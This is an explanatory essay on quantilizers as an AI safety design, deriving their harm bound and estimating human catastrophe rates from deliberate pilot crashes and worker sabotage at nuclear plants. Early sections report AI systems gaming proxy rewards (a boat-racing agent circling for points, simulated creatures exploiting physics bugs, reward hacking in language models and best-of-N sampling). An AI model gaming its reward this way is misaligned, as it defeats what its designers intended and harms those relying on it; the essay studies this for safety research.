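# Whether people cause catastrophes rarely enough for an AI to be built on their behaviour

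## The quantilizer's guarantee and the human harm rate it needs

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that starts from a spread of actions its designers trust, usually the actions people would take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by how well they serve a goal, then picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop of the AAAI, a large AI conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the system's behaviour as somewhere between that of a person and that of a machine that pursues its goal without limit.

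Quantilizers are attractive because they guarantee a limit on expected harm. If a quantilizer picks from the top tenth of human actions, its expected harm is at most ten times that of the people it draws on, even for harms that nobody thought to write into the goal. But the limit is relative to human behaviour, so its worth depends on how often people cause catastrophes when they have the means to do so. Records of sabotage, fraud, accidents and errors make it possible to estimate this rate for some occupations, and the rate limits how selective a quantilizer can safely be.

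### Why full maximisation goes wrong

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy score. This is a measurable goal, such as profit or points in a game, that follows their wishes in ordinary cases but may leave out some harms. A maximiser takes whichever action scores highest. In Taylor's example, a maximiser has the task of making money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, the maximiser takes that plan, without malice or any error in its reasoning.

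Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases of specification gaming in systems that people have built. One system learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling and hitting the same boost repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were meant to evolve to walk, but were scored on speed, grew large legs and fell over. Others exploited errors in the simulated physics to get free energy. The problem persists in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes it as a structural consequence of optimising proxy objectives with capable models, and expresses doubt that the standard fixes to training will remove it.

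A score can be excellent on ordinary behaviour and worthless on rare actions, because rare actions count for so little in the average. Suppose a score overrates actions by no more than 1 unit on average, across the things people ordinarily do. It can then overrate an action that people take half the time by at most 2 units, because a larger error would push the average above 1. But it can overrate an action that people take one time in a million by a million units. A search for the highest score anywhere is therefore likely to end at a rare action. Such failures are known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sorts them into four forms that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. Quantilizers mainly address the "extremal" form, in which a score follows the real goal over the usual range but diverges from it at the extremes.

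### Choosing from the top fraction

Taylor's remedy limits how far a system may depart from ordinary behaviour. The designers fix a base distribution, which gives the probability that a person in the same situation would take each action open to the system. The system ranks the actions by their proxy scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a share q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

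In an invented example, a system must pick one of ten trading plans, with q = 0.2. Only Plan A crashes the market.

| Plan | Profit (proxy score) | Chance that a person picks it | Running total | Chance that the quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| B | 60 | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| C | 45 | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| D | 40 | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| E | 30 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| F | 25 | 15% | 65% | 0 |
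| G | 20 | 15% | 80% | 0 |
| H | 10 | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| I | 5 | 6% | 96% | 0 |
| J | 0 | 4% | 100% | 0 |

Plans A, B and C make up 15% of what people do, so they fit inside the top 20%, and the quantilizer picks each of them five times as often as people do. Only 5 of plan D's 15 percentage points fit, so the quantilizer picks it 25% of the time. It never picks plans E to J. On average a person earns about 28, the quantilizer 49.5 and a maximiser 100. But the quantilizer crashes the market one time in 20, compared with one time in 100 for people and every time for the maximiser.

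With q = 1 the system keeps the whole list and imitates people. As q shrinks towards 0 it acts more like a maximiser, but it still chooses only among things people might do. Real problems have far more than ten possible actions, and nobody can list them all with their probabilities. A system could approximate the procedure by drawing a few thousand actions from a model of human behaviour, scoring them, and picking one at random from the best.

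### The bound and why no other rule beats it

The fivefold increase in the example is the amplification factor, 1/q, and the guarantee follows from it in a few lines. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action on the line has at most that, and an action below the line has zero. So for every action

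Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, measured in any way at all so long as it is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the people's expected cost. The argument does not depend on what c measures, so the designers need not know the cost function, or even suspect that the cost exists. A system that keeps the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that keeps the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high.

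*Embedded Agency* gives the intuition with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. If the heap holds a thousand apples, a system that picks at random from the hundred shiniest has at most a one in a hundred chance of picking the rotten one. If it keeps only the shiniest apple, that may be the rotten one. In general, once q, the fraction of actions the system keeps, is as small as the share of harmful actions in the base distribution, every action it keeps could be harmful and the bound gives no protection.

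The bound describes a worst case. In the table, the risk from plan A rises by the full factor of 5. If plan D were the harmful one, the risk would rise only from 15% to 25%, and if plan G were, the quantilizer would remove the risk altogether. The risk rises by the full factor only when harmful actions score well, as fraud may when the score is profit. Someone who knew how harmful actions tend to score could give a stronger guarantee, but the design is meant to cope with harms that nobody has foreseen.

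The same reasoning covers indirect harm. An old objection to systems that aim for a "good enough" result is that they might build a maximiser and delegate the task to it, since that would be effective. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would delegate this way one time in a million, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% does so at most one time in ten thousand. This bound depends on the one-in-a-million estimate being accurate.

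Taylor also showed that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy score of any policy that meets its constraint. The constraint is that expected cost must stay within 1/q times the human level for every possible cost function. For any action a, one of those functions assigns a cost of 1 to a and 0 to every other action. Its expected cost is the probability of a, so the constraint requires Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for each action separately. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy score under these caps by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

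Best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, has almost the same cap. A model writes N answers, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the one it scores highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability, so N corresponds to 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that the method is open to reward hacking when the scoring model is accurate only on typical answers. This is consistent with the cap, which limits how often a rare bad answer can be picked but loosens as N grows.

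### What the demonstrators must supply

Carey restated the guarantee to show what it requires of the human demonstrators. In what he calls a robust reward problem, the true value of an action is the sum of an explicit reward U, which is the proxy score, and an implicit reward I that nobody has written down. The system does not know I and has only demonstrations, a distribution D of actions that people took. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if the average of I over them is at least −k, which means that when people do the task themselves, the losses the score leaves out average no more than k. He reasons that a good teacher may omit something from the instructions but must then show it in behaviour.

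If the hidden reward is never positive, so that the score can overstate the value of an action and cannot understate it, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

(average proxy score under the quantilizer) − k/q.

In the trading example, the quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on k. Suppose a market crash costs 200, in the same units as profit, and people cause one in every 100 choices, so k is 2. Imitation is then worth about 28 − 2 = 26, and the quantilizer with q = 0.2 is worth at least 49.5 − 10 = 39.5, which is clearly better. If the crash instead costs 1,000, k is 10. Imitation is then worth about 18, and the quantilizer's guaranteed minimum falls to 49.5 − 50 = −0.5. The table and the quality of the score are the same in both cases, but the demonstrators' hidden losses are larger in the second, and the quantilizer can multiply them by up to five. For a catastrophe of fixed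 size, k is the size times the rate at which people cause it, and that rate has to be found empirically.

Carey also proved that if a strategy gives any positive probability to an action that people never take, its performance has no lower limit, because the demonstrations carry no information about that action. This rules out some seemingly reasonable compromises, such as a system that maximises a weighted sum of "score well" and "act like the demonstrators". Such a system generally settles on one fixed action. Where actions form a continuous range, every single action has base probability zero, so the hidden loss may be of any size.

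The quantilizer's guarantee is weaker if actions can have unwritten benefits as well as unwritten losses. If those benefits are at most c per action, the quantilizer may lose a further (1 − q)/q times c, which is 9c when q is 0.1. This is because people's unwritten benefits may have been offsetting their unwritten losses in the average, and selection can remove the benefits while keeping the losses. If the benefits are unlimited but the losses are limited, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The number of catastrophes is never negative, so the plain bound applies to it, but that bound doesn't cover whether the system also forgoes good things that people would have done.

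Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with altered rewards, using recorded human runs as training data: a car that must climb out of a valley (901 runs), a hopping robot (3,835) and a video pinball game (380). In all three, a system trained to maximise the proxy reached a high proxy score but did badly by the true measure. The hopping robot, whose proxy was forward lean, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximiser on every task. With q = 0.01 the quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the theory's guarantee applied.

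These are useful tests of selection, but they have little bearing on rare disasters. Carey notes that the systems saw only samples of human behaviour, not the distribution itself. A set of 380 games is very unlikely to contain something that happens once in a million.

### From a harm rate to a value of q

For catastrophes the bound comes down to a short calculation. Let p be the base harm rate, the probability that one action drawn from the base distribution causes a catastrophe. A quantilizer causes one with probability at most p/q per action. If it takes N actions a year, the expected number of catastrophes a year is at most

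N × p / q.

Let L be the largest expected number a year that those responsible will accept (several industries have published limits of this sort). Keeping the expected number within L requires

q ≥ N × p / L.

Inverting the same condition shows that the human harm rate allows an amplification of at most L / (N × p). If N × p is larger than L, the formula requires a q above 1, which is impossible. Even a system that behaved exactly as people do would then cause too many catastrophes. This can happen even when everyone regards the human record as good, because N is the number of decisions the AI system makes. A person makes some thousands of decisions in a year, while a widely used AI system may make billions.

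The calculation assumes that the AI meets the same mix of situations as the people did, because a harm rate is an average over situations. Suppose that 99% of an occupation's tasks are routine and cause one catastrophe per billion, while the other 1% are emergencies and cause one per ten million. The overall rate is then about two per billion. If the AI's owners leave routine work to cheaper software and use the AI only in emergencies, the relevant rate is one per ten million, about 50 times higher, even though the AI copies people faithfully in every case. The AI can also change the mix itself, when a series of selected actions leads to situations that people rarely reach.

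Another limitation is that N × p / q gives only the expected number of losses, which is the same whether or not the losses are independent. A thousand copies of one AI share the same faults, unlike a thousand human operators, so their losses may cluster. The human operators might cause a single loss every few years, while AI copies with the same expected number might cause none for a long time and then many in a week.

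### Counting rare catastrophes

A rate needs a denominator, or exposure unit, such as a flight, a reactor-year, a person-year or a task. Both p and N must use the same unit. The unit should also correspond to one draw by the quantilizer. In Carey's experiments an "action" was a whole policy for playing a game from start to finish, and the factor 1/q applied once per game.

The choice between time and tasks as the unit can change the answer greatly when the AI works at a different pace from people. Suppose workers in some plant commit one act of sabotage per 100,000 person-years and each does 10,000 tasks a year, which makes one act per billion tasks. If an AI imitates these workers and does ten million tasks in a year, the expected harm is 1 in 100,000 when exposure is measured by time and 1 in 100 when it is measured by tasks, because the AI has done a thousand person-years of work. Time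 seems the better unit if sabotage grows out of grievances that take years to build up, while tasks seem better if it depends on opportunities. Where the cause is uncertain, the cautious course is to use the unit that gives the larger N × p.

Counting catastrophes also requires a rule for what counts as one. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that much theoretical work compares a system only with the best possible result, which doesn't distinguish a slightly disappointing system from a disastrous one. They instead use two reference points, the baseline value and the orthogonal value. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is what a course of events would be worth if it had no connection with human wishes, roughly the world without the benefits of past human effort. Performance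 is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In their toy grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or below is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, because things are worse than if nobody had switched it on, but its performance is only slightly below the baseline on this scale.

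Their definition applies to average performance, judged before the event. A system that has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping everything to the orthogonal value, and otherwise changes nothing, is catastrophic only to degree one in a million. To count events, we need to apply the idea to single outcomes. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys at once a large part of what people had built up or were there to protect, such as an airliner with its passengers, the inhabitants of a district around a chemical works, or the capital of a bank. Near misses, foiled plots and small losses do not count unless there is evidence of how often they grow into catastrophes. The limit L has to refer to the same class of event for the comparison to be meaningful.

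By that standard catastrophes are few, and a rate estimated from a handful of events is uncertain. The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently and at a steady rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly x events is μ^x e^(−μ) / x!. The 95% interval for μ runs from the smallest value that gives a 2.5% chance of at least the observed count to the largest value that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that count. Three observed events give an interval from 0.6 to 8.8, ten give 4.8 to 18.4, and a hundred give 81 to 122. With three events, the true rate may be nearly three times the observed one, or a fifth of it. If events set off imitators or share a cause, they are not independent and the uncertainty is greater than these intervals show.

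Often the count is zero. If the probability of an event is p per trial, the probability of none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so with no events in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. All of the 5% lies on one side because a rate cannot be below zero. The approximation is good for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a more flexible expression for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

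If people have caused no catastrophes in n trials, putting the rule into the formula for q gives the cautious requirement q ≥ 3N / (n × L). Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in a hundred years, so that L = 0.01, and the designers want to keep the top tenth of actions. Then n must be at least 3,000 times N, which means people must have done 3,000 times as much of the work as the AI will do in a year, without a single catastrophe. Few occupations have a record that large if the AI is widely used, though a missing record doesn't show that the AI would be dangerous.

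The rule of three comes from medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and their cautions also apply here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds a zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example that an absence of burglary reports from 99% of a city's people is much better evidence that burglary is rare than the same absence from 10%, which is not even decent evidence. Airliner crashes are hard to overlook, though investigators may disagree for years about whether the pilot crashed deliberately. Spies and fraudsters try to keep their names out of the record altogether. If half of the catastrophes of some kind never come to light, the true p is double the observed one, and the required q also doubles.

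The rule of three can also overstate a rate, because its figure, 3/n, is an upper limit and is large when the record is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators prefer the rule to rates from voluntary reports, and warns that it can make some side effects seem more common than they are.

### A worked example

Suppose the operator on shift at a large dam can open the gates and flood the valley below. Operators have worked 20 million shifts over several decades, and on three of those shifts the operator did this on purpose. The exposure unit is the shift, the catastrophe is a deliberate flood that kills people downstream, and the base harm rate is 3 / 20,000,000, or 1.5 in ten million.

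An AI system will replace operators on 100,000 shifts a year, and the authorities will accept one such flood in ten years, so L = 0.1. If the system only imitated operators, it would cause an expected 100,000 × 0.00000015 = 0.015 floods a year, which is within the limit. The smallest permissible q is 0.015 / 0.1 = 0.15, so the system may keep only the top 15% of what operators would do. The amplification factor is then 1 / 0.15, which means floods could be up to about 6.7 times as likely as under imitation.

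That figure treats three events as an exact measurement of the rate. At the upper end of the Poisson interval, 8.8 events, the smallest permissible q is 0.44 and the amplification factor is at most 2.3. At the lower end, 0.6 events, q could be as small as about 0.03. A careful designer would use the upper end and keep nearly half of the distribution, which gives up most of the benefit of selecting. Even if no floods had been recorded, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at 3 / 20,000,000, the same as the central estimate from three floods, and q could not have gone below 0.15 on that evidence.

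A tenfold change in either of two inputs rules out every quantilizer, and even an exact copy of the human operators. If the authorities will accept only one flood in a hundred years, the formula gives a minimum q of 1.5, which is too high for any of them to meet. The same happens if the limit stays at one in ten years but the AI works a million shifts a year instead of 100,000. Counting in person-years instead of shifts makes no difference as long as the AI works human hours. At 200 shifts a year per operator, the record covers 100,000 person-years and the rate is 3 in 100,000. The AI does 500 person-years of work annually, and multiplying that by the rate again gives 0.015.

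## Airline pilots who crashed their aircraft on purpose

An airliner is the closest real equivalent of the invented dam, because the person at the controls can kill everyone aboard within minutes without an accomplice. Pilots who resent security checks point out that they could destroy an aircraft without smuggling anything onto it. The industry also counts its flights, so the number of opportunities to cause harm is clearer here than in most records of deliberate harm.

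### Six crashes in about a billion flights

*Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2023) counts six airliner crashes that pilots caused deliberately, killing 572 people, in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi and colleagues, 2016), which searched the medical literature and accident databases, found the same six crashes and death toll but marked three of the crashes as only "probable". Neither list includes the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers took the controls.

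| Date | Flight | Deaths | What happened | Standing of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1982 | Japan Air Lines DC-8, Tokyo | 24 | The captain put the aircraft into the water short of the runway while two of his crew fought him for the controls | Firm; a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity |
| August 1994 | Royal Air Maroc ATR-42, Morocco | 44 | The captain apparently switched off the autopilot and flew into the ground | Probable |
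| December 1997 | SilkAir Boeing 737, Indonesia | 104 | The aircraft dived, possibly after the co-pilot had left the cockpit | Probable; US investigators suggested suicide, Indonesian investigators could not determine a cause |
| October 1999 | EgyptAir Boeing 767, Atlantic | 217 | The aircraft dived while the captain was out of the cockpit | Probable; US investigators blamed a co-pilot's control inputs, Egypt rejects this |
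| November 2013 | LAM Mozambique Embraer 190, Namibia | 33 | The captain flew into the ground after the co-pilot had left the cockpit | Not marked as doubtful, though Kenedi and colleagues had only early results |
| March 2015 | Germanwings Airbus A320, France | 150 | The co-pilot locked the captain out and set the autopilot to descend | Official finding of the French investigators |

The figure of a billion flights is approximate, but it is consistent with a rough check. Jenkins and Butterworth cite an estimate of 601 million flights from 2004 to mid-2022 by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Kenedi and colleagues give 18 million for 1998. If the 22 years before 2004 averaged no more than that, they add at most 400 million, for a total of about a billion.

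The base harm rate is six per billion flights, or one in 167 million. With six events, the 95% Poisson interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1 per billion. This interval may be too narrow because it assumes the events are independent, and Kenedi and colleagues report evidence that pilot suicides cluster after news of earlier ones. For example, one private pilot switched off his transponder and flew out over the sea two weeks after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished, when the press was already speculating about its pilots.

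Jenkins and Butterworth's figures don't show a rise in the rate of deliberate crashes per flight. The roughly 400 million flights before 2004 included four such crashes, or ten per billion, and the 601 million after that included two, or about three per billion. Counting two more suspected cases, MH370 and a China Eastern flight, would raise the later rate to nearly seven per billion. There are too few crashes to establish that the rate fell. Jenkins and Butterworth describe the trend as upward because five of the six crashes happened after the start of 1992, but the number of flights also grew.

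### Disputed causes

Investigators have not yet settled the cause of two recent crashes that may belong on the list. In March 2022, China Eastern flight 5735 dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped Chinese investigators recover data from the flight recorders, and published its report on that work on 1 May 2026 after a freedom-of-information request. The report shows that the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" at cruising height, and the engines slowed. A pilot has to pull such a switch up before it will move, so an accidental knock is an unlikely explanation (AsiaOne, 2026).

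The NTSB drew no conclusion about the cause of the China Eastern crash. That is for the Chinese authorities to determine, according to AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash*. Plots in the NTSB's report show both control columns moving forward and the control wheels swinging back and forth. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that this looked like a struggle in the cockpit but was not conclusive, in an article published in the San Mateo Daily Journal. In 2022, unnamed sources had told reporters that somebody in the cockpit began the dive.

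Chinese investigators hold evidence that could settle whether a pilot crashed China Eastern flight 5735 on purpose. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* recounts how NTSB engineers straightened the voice recorder's bent pins, recovered all four channels in excellent quality, and handed over the audio without keeping a copy. China has released neither the audio nor a final report. In 2025 its aviation authority refused a citizen's request for the progress report, citing risks to "national security and social stability". Three pilots were on the flight deck, and no published evidence identifies who moved the fuel switches.

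Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025 and killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. According to the official preliminary findings, summarised by Ryan (2026) in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, both fuel switches moved to cutoff about a second apart. One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other said he had not done it. The switches later went back to "run", and one engine was starting to recover when the recording ended. The investigators did not explain why the switches had moved.

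A mechanical cause was plausible at first because the US Federal Aviation Administration had warned in 2018 that the locks on such switches could disengage, and Air India had not done the voluntary inspections. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism. According to *Air India Crash* (2026), the whole thrust control module was still being examined in Seattle. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots wants investigators to look into an electrical fire on the same aircraft in 2022.

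The claim that one particular pilot cut the fuel comes from a leak by a source who had heard US officials' early assessment. *Indien* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA said publicly in July 2025 that he was confident the fuel control unit had no mechanical fault. On 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the inquiry was in its final stage, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026), but the authorities had set no date for the final report.

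MH370 vanished over the Indian Ocean in 2014 with 239 people aboard. Malaysian investigators concluded that someone had probably flown it there on purpose, but they did not identify who or why. It can therefore be counted as a deliberate crash, but counting it as a crash by a pilot means assuming that a pilot was responsible, which the investigators did not find. Jenkins and Butterworth leave it out, though a 2022 Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal includes it.

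The count is therefore between three and nine, depending on the standard of proof. The last two rows below add about 130 million flights to the total to cover mid-2022 to the end of 2025, based on IATA's yearly figures.

| Crashes included | Count | Flights (billion) | Rate per billion (95% interval) | Expected per year at today's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those not marked "probable" | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 (0.6–8.8) | 0.12 |
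| All six | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 (2.2–13.1) | 0.23 |
| Six, China Eastern and Air India | 8 | 1.13 | 7.1 (3.1–13.9) | 0.27 |
| Those eight and MH370 | 9 | 1.13 | 8.0 (3.6–15.1) | 0.31 |

The disputes change the central estimate by less than a factor of three. The small number of events creates more uncertainty, because with only six crashes the top of the interval is six times the bottom.

A larger error may come from crashes that nobody recognised as deliberate. Kenedi and colleagues had the strong impression that the NTSB records suicide only when the evidence is incontrovertible. In one set of 37 crashes that it classified as suicide, 51% of the pilots had reportedly left a note, compared with 15–38% of people who kill themselves. Investigators may be less likely to reach that verdict when there is no note. In Britain, one researcher classed 0.72% of fatal crashes as definite suicides and a further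 1.69% as probable ones, so under a third of the total were definite. If investigators recognised as small a share of deliberate airliner crashes, the true rate would be about 20 per billion. That seems too high, because they give the loss of an airliner far more attention than the loss of a light aircraft. But IATA (2026) found that states had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and 19% in Africa.

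### What selection would do to the rate

IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. At six deliberate crashes per billion flights, pilots would cause 0.23 a year, or about one every four years. Suppose a quantilizer flew all of those flights, with human pilots as its base distribution. The expected number of deliberate crashes would be at most 2.3 a year with q = 0.1, and at most 23 with q = 0.01. The Poisson interval for the crash rate alone gives a range of 0.9 to 5.1 for the first limit. If the China Eastern and Air India crashes were both deliberate, the two limits rise to 2.7 and 27.

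These numbers are large by the standards of modern aviation. From 2021 to 2025, IATA recorded an average of six fatal accidents and 198 deaths on board a year. The six deliberate crashes killed an average of about 95 people, so 2.3 such crashes a year would kill about 220 people and roughly double the annual toll. At q = 0.01, deliberate crashes would kill about 2,200 people a year. Kenedi and colleagues give 2,429 as the highest annual toll from airliner crashes of all kinds since 1945.

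If regulators would accept one deliberate crash a year worldwide, q would have to be at least 0.23, or 0.51 at the upper end of the interval. If they would accept only one every ten years, even perfect imitation of today's pilots would exceed the limit. But a single airline with only a million flights a year would expect at most 0.06 deliberate crashes a year, or about one every 17 years, even with q = 0.1.

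All of this treats a whole flight, from push-back to parking, as a single choice, so the factor 1/q applies once. A working system would more likely choose again every few seconds. If one bad choice were enough to cause the crash, the total risk would still be p/q, because dividing a flight into a thousand choices also divides the risk into a thousand parts.

A deliberate crash may take several choices. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX* describes how the Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone, set the autopilot to descend, and kept the door locked while others tried to get in. Suppose a crash needs three such steps, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 and 6 in 1,000, each given the steps before it. The probability of all three is then six in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that selects afresh at every step could raise each probability tenfold,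 and so raise their product a thousandfold. The upper limit on the expected number of crashes in a year's flights would then be 232, compared with 2.3 if the quantilizer selected among whole flights.

In another respect, the bound is probably too pessimistic. A quantilizer whose proxy score rewards reaching the destination would discard deliberate crashes, because those flights never arrive. A score that rewards saving fuel would be more dangerous, because shutting off the engines would raise it.

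### Why private flying gives no usable rate

Most pilots who kill themselves by crashing an aircraft are alone in a small one. Smithsonian magazine's *Suicide by Airplane* describes a study in which Vuorio and colleagues attributed 24 of 7,244 fatal US accidents between 1993 and 2012 to deliberate acts by a pilot. They regard that share, 0.33%, as a minimum.

Deliberate crashes make up a far larger share of fatal accidents among airliners. Jenkins and Butterworth put the number of fatal airline crashes in the 2010s at 49, and two of their six deliberate crashes happened in that decade, which makes 4%. The comparison is misleading because the share rises whenever other causes of accidents decline, and bad weather and mechanical failure now bring down few airliners.

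The raw counts suggest the opposite, with 24 deliberate crashes in one country in 20 years and six airliners crashed on purpose worldwide in 40. Without a count of private flights, however, we can't calculate a harm rate from the 24. Most of them also fell short of a catastrophe. Of 78 pilots in the review by Kenedi and colleagues, 65 killed only themselves, and 13 killed other people or tried to. A designer estimating p for an AI that flies passengers would learn little from how often private pilots crash on purpose, though their record gives some idea of what happens when a pilot flies alone.

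### Screening and the second person in the cockpit

The rate of six per billion is for pilots who work under medical checks and usually beside a colleague. If these safeguards greatly lower the rate, an AI that copied the pilots but worked without the safeguards could cause catastrophes more often.

The evidence that medical screening works is weak. Airline pilots must pass periodic medical examinations and are supposed to report any decline in their health between them. French investigators concluded in their BEA report that this process failed to keep the Germanwings co-pilot from flying while he had psychotic symptoms. DW reported that he had told nobody what his doctors recommended, so neither the authorities nor his employer could have acted. Pilots have good reason not to report illness, since doing so can ground them for months without pay.

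Better tests might not help much either. In surveys, between 4% and 8% of airline pilots have said they had contemplated suicide, about the same as in the general population, and almost none of them will ever harm a passenger. A panel that advised the FAA in 2015 found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes. Kenedi and colleagues found no single factor that distinguished the pilots who killed others. New Zealand and Canada require doctors to report a pilot's impairing condition, but the same researchers think this would miss most cases, because the pilots' problems were with money, work or the law.

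The case for a second person in the cockpit is stronger. Kenedi and colleagues judge that the pilot was alone at the controls when he acted in five of the six crashes, though they give four in one passage of their review, as do Jenkins and Butterworth. In the sixth, the Japan Air Lines crash, the crew wrestled with the captain and 147 people survived. If a second person had prevented the other five, the rate would have been one per billion.

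Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In July 2016, EASA revised this to let each airline assess the risk and decide for itself (Flight Safety Foundation). Germany dropped its own two-person rule two years after adopting it. On 18 May 2026, EASA reinstated its original recommendation (EASA, 2026).

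Some of the doubts about the rule were reasonable. The second person is often a flight attendant, who has had less medical and psychological screening than a pilot and who on some aircraft sits behind the remaining pilot, within reach of an axe. It took two men to get even partial control from the Japan Air Lines captain. An extra person can also be dangerous, as in 2023, when an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to cut the engines. The reinforced door that airlines fitted to stop hijackers also prevented the Germanwings captain from getting back into the cockpit.

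Europe has gone ten years under looser rules without another Germanwings, but this is very weak evidence for or against those rules because deliberate crashes are so rare. IATA's figures imply about 8.5 million flights by European airlines in 2025. At the usual rate, ten years of that many flights would produce an average of half a deliberate crash, so the chance of seeing none is about 60%. If the looser rules had doubled the rate, the chance would still be above a third.

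The China Eastern and Air India crashes weaken the case for the rule somewhat, because both aircraft had at least two pilots in the cockpit. If both crashes were deliberate, three of the eight deliberate crashes happened with someone else in the cockpit, compared with one of six without these two. A study of private pilots that Kenedi and colleagues cite found the odds of suicide only 34.8% lower with a second person present, a useful reduction but far from complete protection.

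The difference matters most for an AI that flies with no human beside it. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots are alone for 2% of their flying time and that five of the six crashes happened then. The rate for solitary flying would be 250 crashes per billion flights, and an exact imitation of solitary pilots would crash about ten airliners a year before any selection. That is surely too high, because a pilot who means to crash waits for his chance, and more time alone would not create more pilots with that intention. If only intention mattered, the rate would stay near six per billion and the AI would cause about one crash every four years. The true rate lies between these two, and a better estimate would require a record of how long pilots spend alone and how many who meant to crash never got the chance.

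## Sabotage by workers at nuclear plants

As far as anyone knows, no worker has ever deliberately caused a major release of radioactivity from a power reactor. There are therefore no cases from which to calculate a rate, as there are for airline pilots, who have deliberately crashed at least a few planes. But workers have deliberately damaged nuclear plants many times, and these lesser acts help in judging how reassuring the lack of a major release is.

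### Doel, Koeberg and Surry

The Doel 4 reactor in northern Belgium shut down automatically on 5 August 2014, after its steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. Someone had released all 65,000 litres by hand, without orders, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* put the cost of repairing the turbine at 30 million euros. The operator, Electrabel, also stood to lose up to 40 million euros of income for every month the reactor was idle. The reactor did not restart until 19 December.

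Electrabel's spokesman said no outsiders had entered the plant but would not say whether an employee had caused the leak, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably caused it. The criminal investigation ended after seven years without a result, and Electrabel's *Doel 4* expresses regret that investigators could not identify the person responsible. The leak was almost certainly deliberate and probably caused by an insider, but nobody has established the motive.

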